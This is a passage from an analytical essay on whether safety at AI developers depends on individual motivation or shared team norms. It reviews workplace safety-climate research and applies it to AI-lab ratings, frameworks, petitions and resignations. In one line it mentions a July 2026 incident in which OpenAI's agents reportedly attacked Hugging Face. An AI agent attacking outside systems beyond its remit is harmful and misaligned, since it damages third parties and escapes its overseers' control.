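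Oliver Lüdtke and colleagues developed a model in 2008 that makes this kind of correction by treating the team's value as a latent variable, which the researcher estimates but does not observe. They also found that the plain average can be more accurate when nearly every member of each group has answered. Herbert Marsh and colleagues applied a similar distinction to schools in 2012. Pupils who describe their teacher are all rating the same classroom, whereas a class's average achievement summarizes different pupils. In 2016, Laura Stapleton and colleagues warned that answers about a purely individual characteristic can cluster by group for irrelevant reasons and so look like a group property. The pharmacists' job satisfaction might be an example.

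The distinction resembles a wider one between "reflective" measures, which are effects of the thing measured, and "formative" measures, which are its components. In *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (2011), Edwards argues against formative measurement altogether, on the grounds that when a score combines different things, one can't tell which of them caused it to change. He is writing about questionnaire items, but the objection also applies to teams. A rise in a team's average commitment could mean that everyone became slightly more careful or that one careless member left.

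Edwards also points out that researchers sometimes conclude that items must be formative because they correlate poorly, but the items may just be bad reflective measures. Similarly, if a launch team's members disagree about its safety norm, a researcher shouldn't just relabel the average as a sum of individual views, because the team may lack a norm or the question may have been unclear.

Nijstad, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Aggregation in Team Research*, argue that researchers should base how they combine answers on theory about what the variable is. They discuss agreement within teams as an issue for reflective team properties, and treat formative properties separately.

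The theory also has to hold at the team level. Clayton, in a dissertation that uses data on more than 3,000 project teams, criticises checking only at the individual level whether a questionnaire's items belong together. Two items might correlate across individuals because cheerful people agree with both, yet distinguish teams in different ways.

Safety climate fits the rater model fairly well, because members can observe whether a supervisor overrules people who stop a launch. A safety norm is a harder case, because it consists of the members' own expectations. When the fifth member of Team F answers 1, she may be misreporting what her colleagues expect, which would make her a poor rater. But if she herself expects nobody to stop a launch, the norm is weaker, because her expectation is part of it. Researchers can separate the two cases by asking each member what she expects of her colleagues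 and what she thinks they expect of her. They can then average the first set of answers to measure the norm and check the second set against the first.

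## Which level predicts safe conduct in hazardous industries

Researchers could test the individual position against the collective one by measuring motivation and climate in the same teams and estimating

conduct = a + b × (members' average safety motivation) + c × (shared safety climate)

A study might measure conduct as the share of required checks that a team completes. If c, the coefficient on climate, is close to zero, climate adds little to what motivation already predicts, as the individual position implies. If c is positive, a team with a better climate tends to complete more checks than an equally motivated team with a worse one.

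Most of the relevant research comes from hospitals, factories, building sites and similar workplaces. It tests the collective position only indirectly, because the researchers usually measured climate, not norms. They also seldom estimated b and c together, so some of the comparisons below use correlations published for other purposes.

### How climate and motivation affect each other

Neal and Griffin (2006) followed employees of an Australian hospital over several years. They surveyed them twice about safety climate, their own safety motivation and how safely they worked, and compared the answers with accident records from a five-year period. Safety motivation meant a person's willingness to make an effort to work safely and the value they placed on doing so. Motivation was each person's own score, while climate was the average for their work group. The results suggest a sequence:

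1. Members of groups with better average climates at the first survey later became more motivated to work safely, relative to where they had started.
2. More motivated individuals later reported safer behaviour, again relative to where they had started.
3. Groups whose average behaviour improved went on to have fewer accidents.

This can be read as supporting both positions. Climate affected behaviour through individual motivation, which fits the individual position, but that motivation depended on the group. If two launch teams began the year equally committed and only one had a good climate, an auditor's January count of committed people could be wrong for both teams by December.

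The study's strength is that it measured changes over time. Its main weakness is its small sample, since only about 135 people at one hospital answered both surveys. They also rated their own behaviour. In addition, a new manager could have improved a group's climate first and its members' motivation later, without the first change causing the second.

Safety climate may also affect how workers respond to their supervisor. Lu and colleagues surveyed workers in construction teams in China about their goals and their supervisor's leadership, and a month later about safety climate. Workers whose supervisors rewarded safe work and corrected mistakes cared more about being judged well on safety, and this relationship was stronger in teams with better climates. Workers whose supervisors inspired them with a vision of safety were more eager to learn, but climate made no difference to this relationship.

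In the same data, how critically workers judged a colleague's near miss correlated more strongly with their goals (0.23 for wanting to be judged well and 0.17 for wanting to learn) than with their own perception of the climate (0.12). This slightly favours the individual position. However, judging a colleague in a story differs from working safely, and the researchers measured climate after the goals it was supposed to influence.

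### Individuals and groups compared

Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined 90 studies published up to September 2008. They analysed individual and group climate separately. They counted a study as measuring group climate if its researchers had checked that group members agreed before averaging their answers, or had collected the data at group level, for instance from supervisors. The table gives their average correlations, corrected for measurement error. "Job attitudes" means job satisfaction and commitment to the organisation.

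| Measure | Safe behaviour | Accidents and injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person's safety motivation | 0.57 (1,393 people) | −0.20 (911 people) |
| A person's perception of safety climate | 0.49 (15,327 people) | −0.14 (27,639 people) |
| Group safety climate | 0.51 (598 groups) | −0.39 (421 groups) |
| A person's job attitudes | 0.25 (924 people) | −0.17 (20,078 people) |

Motivation and group climate predicted safe behaviour about equally well. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.36 to 0.78 for motivation, 0.36 to 0.66 for group climate), so neither is clearly the better predictor. Both predicted safe behaviour better than general job attitudes did, which supports asking staff about safety specifically instead of relying on a satisfaction survey.

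Group climate correlated more strongly with voluntary safety behaviour, such as helping colleagues and speaking up (0.59), than with following mandatory rules (0.40). Christian and colleagues had expected this, because workers have to follow the rules whatever the climate, but the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, climate would matter more at an AI developer that leaves engineers to decide whether to stop a launch than at one with a strict rule for when to stop.

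These correlations don't show whether climate helps predict safe conduct beyond what motivation already predicts. Christian and colleagues tested a model in which an individual's perception of climate affects behaviour only through motivation and knowledge. The model fitted the data acceptably after they added a link from motivation to knowledge. They noted that further links would improve the fit, but kept the simpler model.

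Their correlations allow a rough check of whether climate has a link of its own. Perceived climate correlates with behaviour at 0.49 and with motivation at 0.46, and motivation correlates with behaviour at 0.57. In a regression that includes both, the standardised coefficient for climate is

(0.49 − 0.57 × 0.46) / (1 − 0.46²) = 0.29

The coefficient for motivation is 0.44. Motivation alone accounts for about 32% of the variation in behaviour, and adding climate raises this to about 39%. Adding safety knowledge to the regression lowers the coefficient for climate to 0.21, which is still well above zero.

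People who perceive a better climate seem to behave more safely than equally motivated people who do not. This is only a rough estimate, because the correlations come from different sets of studies and only three samples link climate to motivation. The result also concerns one person's *perception* of climate, so a defender of the individual position could accept it and add perceptions to the individual characteristics that matter.

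### Why groups can look more predictable than people

Safety climate correlates with accidents at −0.39 for groups and −0.14 for individuals, the largest difference in the table. Christian and colleagues suggest that climate has more influence when people share the same view of their workplace. But the group correlation could be larger even if climate worked entirely through individuals, because chance affects a group's accident rate less than one person's record.

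Suppose half of a company's workers are careful and have a 5% chance of an accident each year, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. Nobody influences anybody else. Most careless workers will get through the year without an accident and some careful ones will have one, so the correlation between carelessness and accidents is only about 0.10.

Now suppose the company puts the careful workers in some crews of twenty and the careless ones in others. Each worker's risk stays the same, but averaging over twenty people removes much of the effect of luck. The correlation between a crew's carelessness and its accident rate is about 0.39.

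Groups in the real studies were not sorted so neatly, so the same thing may not have happened there. But the invented figures show that a stronger correlation at group level is not enough to establish a group effect. Even without a group effect, a developer trying to predict which teams will have problems could find team averages more useful than individual scores.

### Engagement and satisfaction as rivals

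Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, combined 203 samples covering 186,440 people. They found that engaged employees worked more safely and burnt-out employees less safely, which agrees with Gallup's finding that more engaged units have fewer accidents. But they defined "engagement" more broadly than the Utrecht scale does, so their result does not isolate energy and absorption.

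The study also compared workplace features across industries. The most important hazard or pressure varied by industry, but a supportive environment explained the most variation among the helpful features in every industry. This suggests that an employee's engagement and safety both depend partly on the people around them. Because the category covers leadership and support from colleagues as well as safety climate, the result cannot show how much of this is due to a shared climate.

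*A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety*, a later paper by Beus, Dhanani and McCord, compared climate perceptions with personality. Climate perceptions accounted for most of the explained variation in safety-related behaviour, but agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism also contributed, so hiring probably matters too. Like most of the data in Christian and colleagues' analysis, these perceptions came from individuals, so the comparison is between personality and psychological climate.

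Two surveys of American fire departments allow a comparison of safety climate, engagement and satisfaction at the department level. Geczik, Lee and colleagues (*An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes*, 2024) analysed answers from 22,719 people in 275 departments in 2017–2018 and 16,882 people in 170 departments in 2019–2020. They averaged the answers within each department. Two scales measured climate, one about management's commitment to safety and one about supervisors' support for it. The table shows how strongly each average correlated with the department's average safety behaviour.

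| Department average | 2017–2018 | 2019–2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management commitment to safety | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Supervisor support for safety | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Engagement on medical calls | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| Engagement on fire calls | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Climate had the strongest correlations in both surveys. Engagement had a weak relationship with safety behaviour in the first survey and almost none in the second. This is consistent with the suspicion that people can be absorbed in their work without doing it safely.

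Satisfaction seems to have predicted safety behaviour mainly because satisfied departments also had better climates. In a regression that includes both satisfaction and members' ratings of management's commitment to safety, calculated from the published correlations, the standardised coefficients are 0.48 for commitment and 0.00 for satisfaction in the first survey, and 0.41 and 0.05 in the second. Adding satisfaction therefore hardly improves a prediction based on the commitment ratings.

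This is some of the clearest evidence against assuming that a satisfied workforce is a safe one. It is weaker evidence against the individual position, because the surveys measured satisfaction but not motivation to work safely. A department whose members wanted to work safely might have scored well on both climate and behaviour. The calculation also does not adjust for differences in department size, and the departments volunteered for the surveys.

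Climate scores for management commitment were practically unrelated to whether firefighters followed established protocols on fire calls (correlations of 0.01 and −0.11). Scores for supervisor support were slightly better predictors (0.22 and 0.16).

The results for injuries were inconsistent. In the first survey, each additional point of supervisor support on a 100-point scale was associated with 5% lower odds that a firefighter had been injured in the past year. In the second, there was no clear relationship. Management commitment was associated with 2% lower odds per point in the first survey, but the relationship disappeared when the researchers accounted for whether departments were staffed by career firefighters or volunteers. Volunteer departments rated management more highly (80 points on average, compared with 69) and reported injuries at half the rate (8.8% of members, compared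 with 17.5%). Volunteers may have had fewer injuries for reasons unrelated to climate, such as attending fewer calls.

### Asking about "I" or about "we"

Wallace's *Change the Referent* is a meta-analysis of research on many kinds of workplace climate. It compares how well direct consensus items (such as "My manager listens to my safety concerns") and referent-shift items (such as "Managers here listen to people's safety concerns") predict group outcomes.

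Referent-shift measures better predicted job performance and customer service performance, while direct consensus measures better predicted job attitudes. The strength of the relationship between climate and performance also depended on how researchers combined the performance data.

One explanation is that survey questions predict best when they are about the same thing as the outcome. Job attitudes are about the respondent, so questions about the respondent's own experience should predict them better. A team's performance depends on how its members work together, and members report what they have seen of this when they answer questions about the team.

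A developer that wants to predict whether a team will stop an unsafe launch should therefore include survey questions about the team. To learn who is unhappy enough to resign, it should also ask employees about themselves.

The evidence for this advice is indirect, since serving customers well is not the same as working safely. Studies that use different wordings may also differ in other ways, such as team size. The most useful test would be to give both wordings to the same teams and compare how well each predicts an independent record of safe conduct.

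These results also do not show that team norms predict better than individual motivation, because both kinds of item in Wallace's comparison are about the workplace. "My manager listens to my safety concerns" describes the respondent's experience of a manager. An item about the respondent's own motivation would be something like "I would rather miss a deadline than skip a safety test." The results are relevant to how to word a climate survey, but they do not show how well a survey of personal commitment would have done.

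### Experiments with supervisors

Correlations don't show whether a better climate makes people work more safely. Experiments provide better evidence, because researchers change something and see what happens.

In *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety*, Zohar (2002) worked with line supervisors and their crews in equipment maintenance. Christian and colleagues' data set lists 33 groups for this study. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers about their recent exchanges with their supervisor, and each supervisor received weekly feedback on how often these exchanges had concerned safety. The supervisors' managers saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety had priority over speed and schedules.

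Supervisors who received the feedback talked about safety more often, and their crews had fewer minor injuries, used earplugs more and gave higher safety climate scores. The crews' improvements lasted after the intervention. Supervisors in the control groups did not change how often they talked about safety.

In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication*, Zohar and Polachek (2014) randomly assigned supervisors to an experimental or a control group. Seven to nine workers per supervisor described the messages they had received in their latest conversation with that supervisor. Over 12 weeks, supervisors in the experimental group had two individual feedback sessions on how well their messages combined safety and productivity, while those in the control group had none.

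The researchers gave workers questionnaires eight weeks before and eight weeks after the intervention. In the experimental group, safety climate, safety behaviour and teamwork improved. Its safety audit scores, which did not depend on the workers' answers, also improved. The control group stayed the same, except that its reported safety behaviour got worse.

In these experiments, the company got safer conduct from existing crews by changing what their supervisors talked about. This counts against a version of the individual position that treats motivation as a fixed trait people bring to the job.

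The results could still be explained by individual motivation if that motivation can change. Hearing about safety every day may have made each worker more motivated, as Neal and Griffin's results would suggest, and neither experiment separates that effect from a change in what the crew shared. Workers might also have used earplugs because they thought the supervisor would notice, in which case the improvement would have come from the supervisor's authority and not required any expectation among coworkers.

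To separate these explanations, researchers could give some workers safety messages in private and give others the same messages in front of their crew. Both groups would have the same reason to become more motivated, but only the second would know that their colleagues had heard the messages too. If the second group worked more safely, the difference would have to come from workers' beliefs about one another.

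### When the same people report everything

Same-source bias can arise when the same people rate both a supposed cause and its effect. A cheerful worker may rate his team's climate and his own motivation and behaviour too high, while a gloomy colleague may rate all three too low. The ratings will then correlate even if none of the three affects the others.

Waiting between surveys only partly solves this problem. Mazzetti and colleagues surveyed Italian construction workers before and after a 16-hour safety course. Workers who perceived a better climate before the course also perceived more risk and knew more about safety, and they reported safer behaviour afterwards. But someone who tends to give favourable answers at the start of a course will probably still do so at the end.

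Christian and colleagues looked for same-source bias by comparing workers' own reports with records and outside observations. Climate correlated more strongly with accidents in medical and official records than with accidents that workers reported themselves, the opposite of what serious bias should produce. At group level, the correlation was −0.42 for recorded accidents and −0.21 for self-reported ones. At individual level, the correlations were −0.20 and −0.13.

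This is reassuring for research on accidents, although the group figure for self-reports comes from only two samples. It is less reassuring for research on behaviour, because workers reported their own behaviour in 30 of the 31 samples that related an individual's perception of climate to behaviour. That left only one sample to compare with the self-reports.

Same-source bias also affects comparisons between levels, because workers supplied 92% of the individual-level measures of safety behaviour and accidents but only 32% of the group-level ones. The bias could therefore inflate the results for individual perceptions more than those for group climate. Without it, group climate might be the better predictor of behaviour as well as of accidents.

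The fire department surveys have the same weakness, because firefighters reported climate, behaviour and injuries in one questionnaire. Averaging over a department does not remove the bias if some departments are generally more cheerful than others. One remedy is to split each team at random and measure climate from one half's answers and behaviour from the other's. A better one is to measure behaviour using a source other than the survey.

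*Exploring the Relationship between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) reports a safety culture survey of 2,876 people at 63 sites, covering nearly all American nuclear power stations. It compares the site averages with separate indicators of plant performance, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and regulators' findings. Sites with better scores tended to perform better in the same period. The evidence that the scores also predicted later performance was more tentative, and the correlations varied by indicator.

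Nuclear power is a closer comparison for AI developers than construction is, because the most serious accidents would harm the public and are too rare to count. The study had to rely on early signs of trouble, as would any study of AI developers. But it did not measure individual motivation, so it cannot show whether the more successful sites had stronger shared cultures or more conscientious staff. With only 63 sites and many possible correlations, some of the relationships may also be due to chance.

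### Accidents as a poor measure

In Christian and colleagues' data, even safe behaviour correlated only modestly with accidents (−0.31), partly because luck affects who gets hurt. A climate score that predicts behaviour quite well will therefore usually predict accidents less well, so a weak correlation between climate and accidents is not good evidence that climate has no effect on conduct.

Injuries can also affect safety climate. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, 2010), a meta-analysis, found that injuries predicted later climate more strongly than climate predicted later injuries. Workers who see a colleague get hurt may conclude that management does not care about safety. Many of the studies that Christian and colleagues combined measured climate and accidents at the same time, so part of their correlation of −0.39 may reflect the effect of accidents on climate.

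Injury records are also incomplete. Beus cites an audit suggesting that up to two thirds of injuries may go unreported. Missing reports would distort research most if they were more common in teams with poor climates, where people have more reason to fear the consequences of reporting. Such teams could appear safer than they are, which would hide some of the benefit of a good climate. Similarly, a team at an AI developer that reported no incidents might be careful, or it might have had incidents that it didn't report.

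### The survey before the Snorre A blowout

In *Safety Culture Assessment* (2009), the sociologist Stian Antonsen compared a survey with what investigators found after a major accident. On 28 November 2004, gas escaped from a well beneath Snorre A, an oil and gas platform in the Norwegian North Sea. Nobody died, but the gas could have ignited and destroyed the platform.

A survey of the platform's workforce the year before the blowout gave a favourable picture of its safety culture. The investigations after the blowout reported that people had departed from procedures, had not assessed risks properly and had planned the work on the well badly. Antonsen therefore doubted that such surveys can reveal how likely an organisation is to have a major accident.

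The contrast is less stark for two reasons. Investigators who know that an accident has happened look for failures, and might have found similar ones on platforms that had no accident. The survey was also about a year old, and even an accurate survey can become misleading in that time. Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, describe changes in climate over time as a neglected problem in this research.

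But the case fits a weakness of surveys that a larger sample would not remove. If everyone on a platform regards a shortcut as normal, nobody will mention it when asked whether people there work safely. Their answers will all be favourable, so the survey will pass any test of agreement. Questions about individual motivation would not necessarily reveal the problem either, since people can sincerely care about safety and not realise that a familiar practice is dangerous.

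One case cannot show how often surveys fail in this way, and the nuclear study suggests that they are often informative. Auditors should compare survey answers with records of what people did. At an AI developer, an auditor could check, for each of the last ten launches, which safety tests were unfinished, who knew, and whether anyone asked for a delay. If employees say in the survey that people always speak up, but the records show ten unfinished tests and no objections, the auditor should trust the records over the survey.

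## What is known about safety norms inside AI developers

The public evidence about safety at AI developers consists mostly of written policies, outside ratings, open letters and statements by current and former employees, and little of it was designed to measure norms. Two teams whose members care equally about safety but expect different things of one another could work for companies with the same policies, ratings and number of employees signing letters. Employees' accounts come closer to describing norms, but most can be explained in more than one way.

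### Policies and ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine developers using 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts graded the companies in each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

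Governance and accountability is the domain closest to norms. Its four indicators are the company's structure and mandate, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, how good that policy is, and the company's reporting culture and whistleblowing record.

| Developer | Overall grade | Governance and accountability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− |
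| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| Z.ai | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

A company's structure and whistleblowing policy are global properties, meaning they don't depend on what its employees think. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), from an earlier edition, lists OpenAI as having published its full policy on raising concerns, Anthropic fragments of its policy, and DeepSeek nothing. An OpenAI engineer who finds a safety test unfinished can therefore look up how to report it. Whether she does may also depend on what she thinks her teammates would say about her afterwards, which the policy doesn't cover.

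The indicator for reporting culture is closer to what safety climate researchers look for, because it considers what happens to people who speak up. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the Future of Life Institute thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) and by "other suppression of dissent". It advised Meta to "align culture with policy". Employees who see their company enforce such an agreement have good reason to conclude that criticism is risky. But this is an outsider's inference from what management did, and a team at Meta might support a dissenter even if it expected management to punish her.

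The institute's questionnaire has 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies, and each company answers as a single respondent. This is a sensible way to find out whether a policy covers contractors, but it would be a poor way to learn what employees expect of one another, just as asking a chief executive would be.

The grades could still correlate with safety climate, as inspectors' rankings did in Zohar's study of Israeli factories. Checking this would require climate scores from the nine developers. Even a strong correlation would apply only to whole companies and could hide differences between their teams.

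In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety framework is a policy in which a developer explains how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. Risk culture was one of six topics under risk governance, where the median score was 20%. A company that adopted the best commitment among the twelve frameworks on each governance criterion would have scored 75%.

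These percentages measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and that they scored the presence of commitments, not their quality. A developer could earn points for a paragraph on risk culture that its engineers have never read, and miss points for a rule its teams follow but have not recorded. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which may also give lawyers a reason to keep written commitments short.

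The frameworks are more useful for showing where norms would have the most influence. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision. If climate matters more for voluntary conduct than for following mandatory rules, as Christian and colleagues' figures tentatively suggested, vague frameworks leave more to what people on the team expect. But even a team with a firm norm of stopping launches would stop few of them if executives routinely reversed its decisions. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

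A change to a written policy may also affect norms, since employees can see it. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain dangers. Some employees might conclude that nobody will be expected to stop anything, while others might decide that they now have to rely on each other instead of on the pledge. Readers can't tell from the revised documents which reaction employees had.

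### The EU's code of practice

Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can demonstrate compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. Its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), includes a measure "to promote a healthy risk culture" (Measure 8.3). Signatories recognise that this measure doesn't change their obligations under EU whistleblower law, so a company can't treat a healthy culture and legal protection for whistleblowers as substitutes.

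Other measures in the same chapter are easier for companies to document. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists some of them alongside each developer's own framework. Signatories will base decisions to proceed with a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, and will assign responsibility for those risks at all levels of the organisation. An auditor can check an assignment of responsibility by reading it and asking the person named.

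A statement about culture is easy to copy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer, basing it mainly on the EU's code. The framework has a heading for promoting a healthy risk culture, next to those for defining responsibilities and allocating resources. Two developers could adopt the same text under that heading and have very different teams. An anonymous staff survey would be better evidence that a developer had promoted a healthy risk culture, provided it included questions about colleagues as well as the respondent.

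### Counting signatures

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies have backed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". She describes it as one of several letters that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed at important moments in the companies' dealings with the government.

The number of signatures is an additive measure, since each person who signs raises it by one, whoever else has signed. Suppose 40 people sign a letter at a company with 40 teams of ten. They could be one person from each team, who may feel isolated there, or everyone on four teams. Only the second pattern hints that some teams have a property that others lack. Even then, the four teams might have signed because they share a manager who asked them to.

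The number of signatories also needs to be compared with the size of the workforce. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, puts Anthropic's headcount in November 2026 at more than 5,000. If 1,000 signatories had all worked there, they would have made up at most a fifth of the company, and in fact they were spread over several employers. Signatures on different letters can't be added together either, because the same person may have signed several. The Irish Times, in an article from The New York Times, reported that some AI workers joked they had lost count of how many they had signed.

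Signatories also select themselves. People who did not sign may disagree with a letter, dislike its wording, never have seen it, or agree with it but fear for their jobs. That fear is unlikely to affect everyone equally. Curi reports that the best researchers are so scarce that those at the top have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives them far more leverage over their employers than a contractor who tests models has. The list of signatories could therefore overstate concern among famous researchers relative to everyone else, and understate concern in the workforce as a whole.

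Surveying a random sample of employees would deal with self-selection if most of them answered. If 70% said their company should slow down, that would be a sound estimate of the share of employees who think so. But it would still be a sum of individual views about company strategy, which is weak evidence of what a team does on launch day.

Letters may matter more as a cause of norms than as a measure of them. An engineer who thinks she is alone in her concern may realize she isn't when she sees four teammates' names on a public list, and those four also learn about each other. In the earlier example of five engineers who would each back a stop if at least three others did, such a list could move the whole team from no support to full support without changing anyone's preferences. A confidential survey could have this effect only if someone published the results.

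Some employees are trying to bring this about. The Irish Times describes a group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". If its members came to expect one another to refuse certain work, they would have a safety norm. But that norm would belong to a network that crosses company boundaries, and a launch team with one member in the coalition might not change.

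### David Robinson on OpenAI's culture

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In October 2026 he explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wanted the debate to go deeper than particular rules or new laws, and wrote, "We need to talk about culture," as quoted in Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*.

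Robinson uses "culture" for several things that organisational psychologists would separate:

- Assumptions: OpenAI's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", in words quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.
- Habits: he regards incidents such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, another AI company, as typical of an industry whose people work with such speed and flexibility.
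- Strategy: the company practises "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear.
- Engineering: AI developers lack the redundancy of aviation. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), an interview transcript, he points out that a tired aircraft mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster, because there are fail-safes.

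Iterative deployment is a strategy that a company's leaders can adopt or abandon, and a fail-safe is engineering designed to work even when people are careless, so neither is a norm. The remarks about optimism and habits do suggest something shared. If people at OpenAI expect one another to launch now and repair later, the company has a strong norm about safety that is the opposite of Team A's, and an engineer who asks for a delay is breaking it.

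Robinson saw 12 launches, which makes him a better witness than someone who knew only one team. But he saw them from the safety side and, like the testers in Team D, may have seen the situation differently from the people who built the models. People who resign in protest are also more likely to be dissatisfied than those who stay.

His account is also compatible with the individual position. He writes that the moment requires humility, which "isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". A company that hired only very confident people could be optimistic even if none of them influenced the others. Following cautious newcomers could show which explanation is right. If they soon launch as readily as their colleagues, they have probably learned a norm. If they stay cautious and others outnumber them, the optimism is closer to a sum of individual temperaments.

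Robinson also thought he should have stayed and fought to change OpenAI's thinking, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. This could mean that he expected no support from colleagues, as a member of Team B would, or equally that they agreed with him but had no time to act.

OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and Mint reports that the company is also working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The reply is about the company's decisions, so it doesn't contradict what Robinson wrote about assumptions and habits. Executives can hold back a model even if nobody on the team preparing it would have asked for a delay. If they do so often enough, employees may come to believe that safety has priority.

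### Reactions to Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said publicly that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times, a colleague wrote in a group chat of Anthropic employees, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote approvingly that Coxon had taken the group chat public.

If the members of the chat had "all been saying" the same thing, they already knew about each other's concerns and had been keeping them from the public. The messages therefore suggest that this was not the end of a period of pluralistic ignorance, though it may look like one.

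Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the same reporters that people had long been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist". He doesn't work for a developer, and he was describing fear of the public's reaction rather than a mistaken belief about what colleagues think. But employees who keep quiet in public may also keep quiet in meetings, which could mislead colleagues outside the chat about their views.

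"We all" presumably refers to the people in the chat, who may have joined because they were worried. Pluralistic ignorance could therefore exist in the rest of the company. People in the chat might *overestimate* how many of their colleagues agree with them, while a worried engineer who isn't in such a chat might underestimate it. To find out, a researcher would have to ask employees inside and outside the chat what they think and what they believe everyone else thinks.

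A norm of discretion would explain the events at least as well. Employees may have expected one another to discuss their fears in private and leave public statements to the company. After Coxon spoke publicly, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke publicly about their fears. One would expect this if each of them was willing to speak once somebody else had.

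But people can act at the same time without influencing one another. The attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed many researchers in July, and The Irish Times reports that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered afterwards to discuss what to do. Each may already have been considering a public statement for her own reasons. Journalists were also looking for such statements in the week after Coxon resigned, so comments that would have gone unnoticed in June became news.

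The messages are therefore good evidence that a number of people at Anthropic agree about how dangerous AI is. They are much weaker evidence of a safety norm, because the members of Team B could have written every one of them. None of the quoted messages concerns what a colleague should do about an unfinished test. Six of the people interviewed said that some employees urged executives to pause development, but employees can ask management to act whether or not they hold one another to a norm.

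### Divisions inside the companies

When Anthropic became a public company two months after Coxon left, its president, Daniela Amodei, stressed its "safety-first" culture. However, Nolan reports, citing three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. A spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

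Anthropic's history suggests how such a change could happen. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. These people would have been similar from the start because of who chose to join and who was hired, so their agreement about safety was never strong evidence of a norm.

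Growth can reduce a company's average commitment to safety without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a developer has 300 employees, 90% of whom would rather miss a deadline than skip a safety test, and it hires 4,700 more, of whom 60% would. The share across the company falls to about 62%. The effect on its norms depends on where the new people work. A newcomer who joins a team of experienced colleagues may learn within weeks that they expect her to stop a launch if a test is unfinished. But if the company has 500 teams of ten, at least 200 will have none of the original employees and would have to develop the norm themselves or learn it from another team.

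If early and later employees now expect different things of each other, Anthropic has subgroups, and a company-wide average would describe neither group. The five people's account could also reflect a decline in average commitment. Or every team may have kept its norm, since people who remember working with a few dozen colleagues may find any organisation of 5,000 less united. To distinguish these explanations, an outsider would need to know whether the differences follow seniority, department or neither.

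Curi describes a division by rank, in which a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other developers has challenged executives and influenced company policy. Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, such as a transparency bill in Illinois. Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI attributes its positions mainly to what it sees its own technology doing. People close to the companies also told Curi that executives were responding to a political backlash.

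If the researchers are as influential as Curi reports, their influence is a configural property, because it depends on a few people whom the company can't easily replace. It would barely show in a survey average, since a few dozen researchers have little effect on the mean of several thousand answers. It may also be less durable than a shared norm, because it would shrink if these researchers left or their skills became less scarce. The reported successes concern laws and donations, so they don't show whether the researchers could also delay the company's next model.

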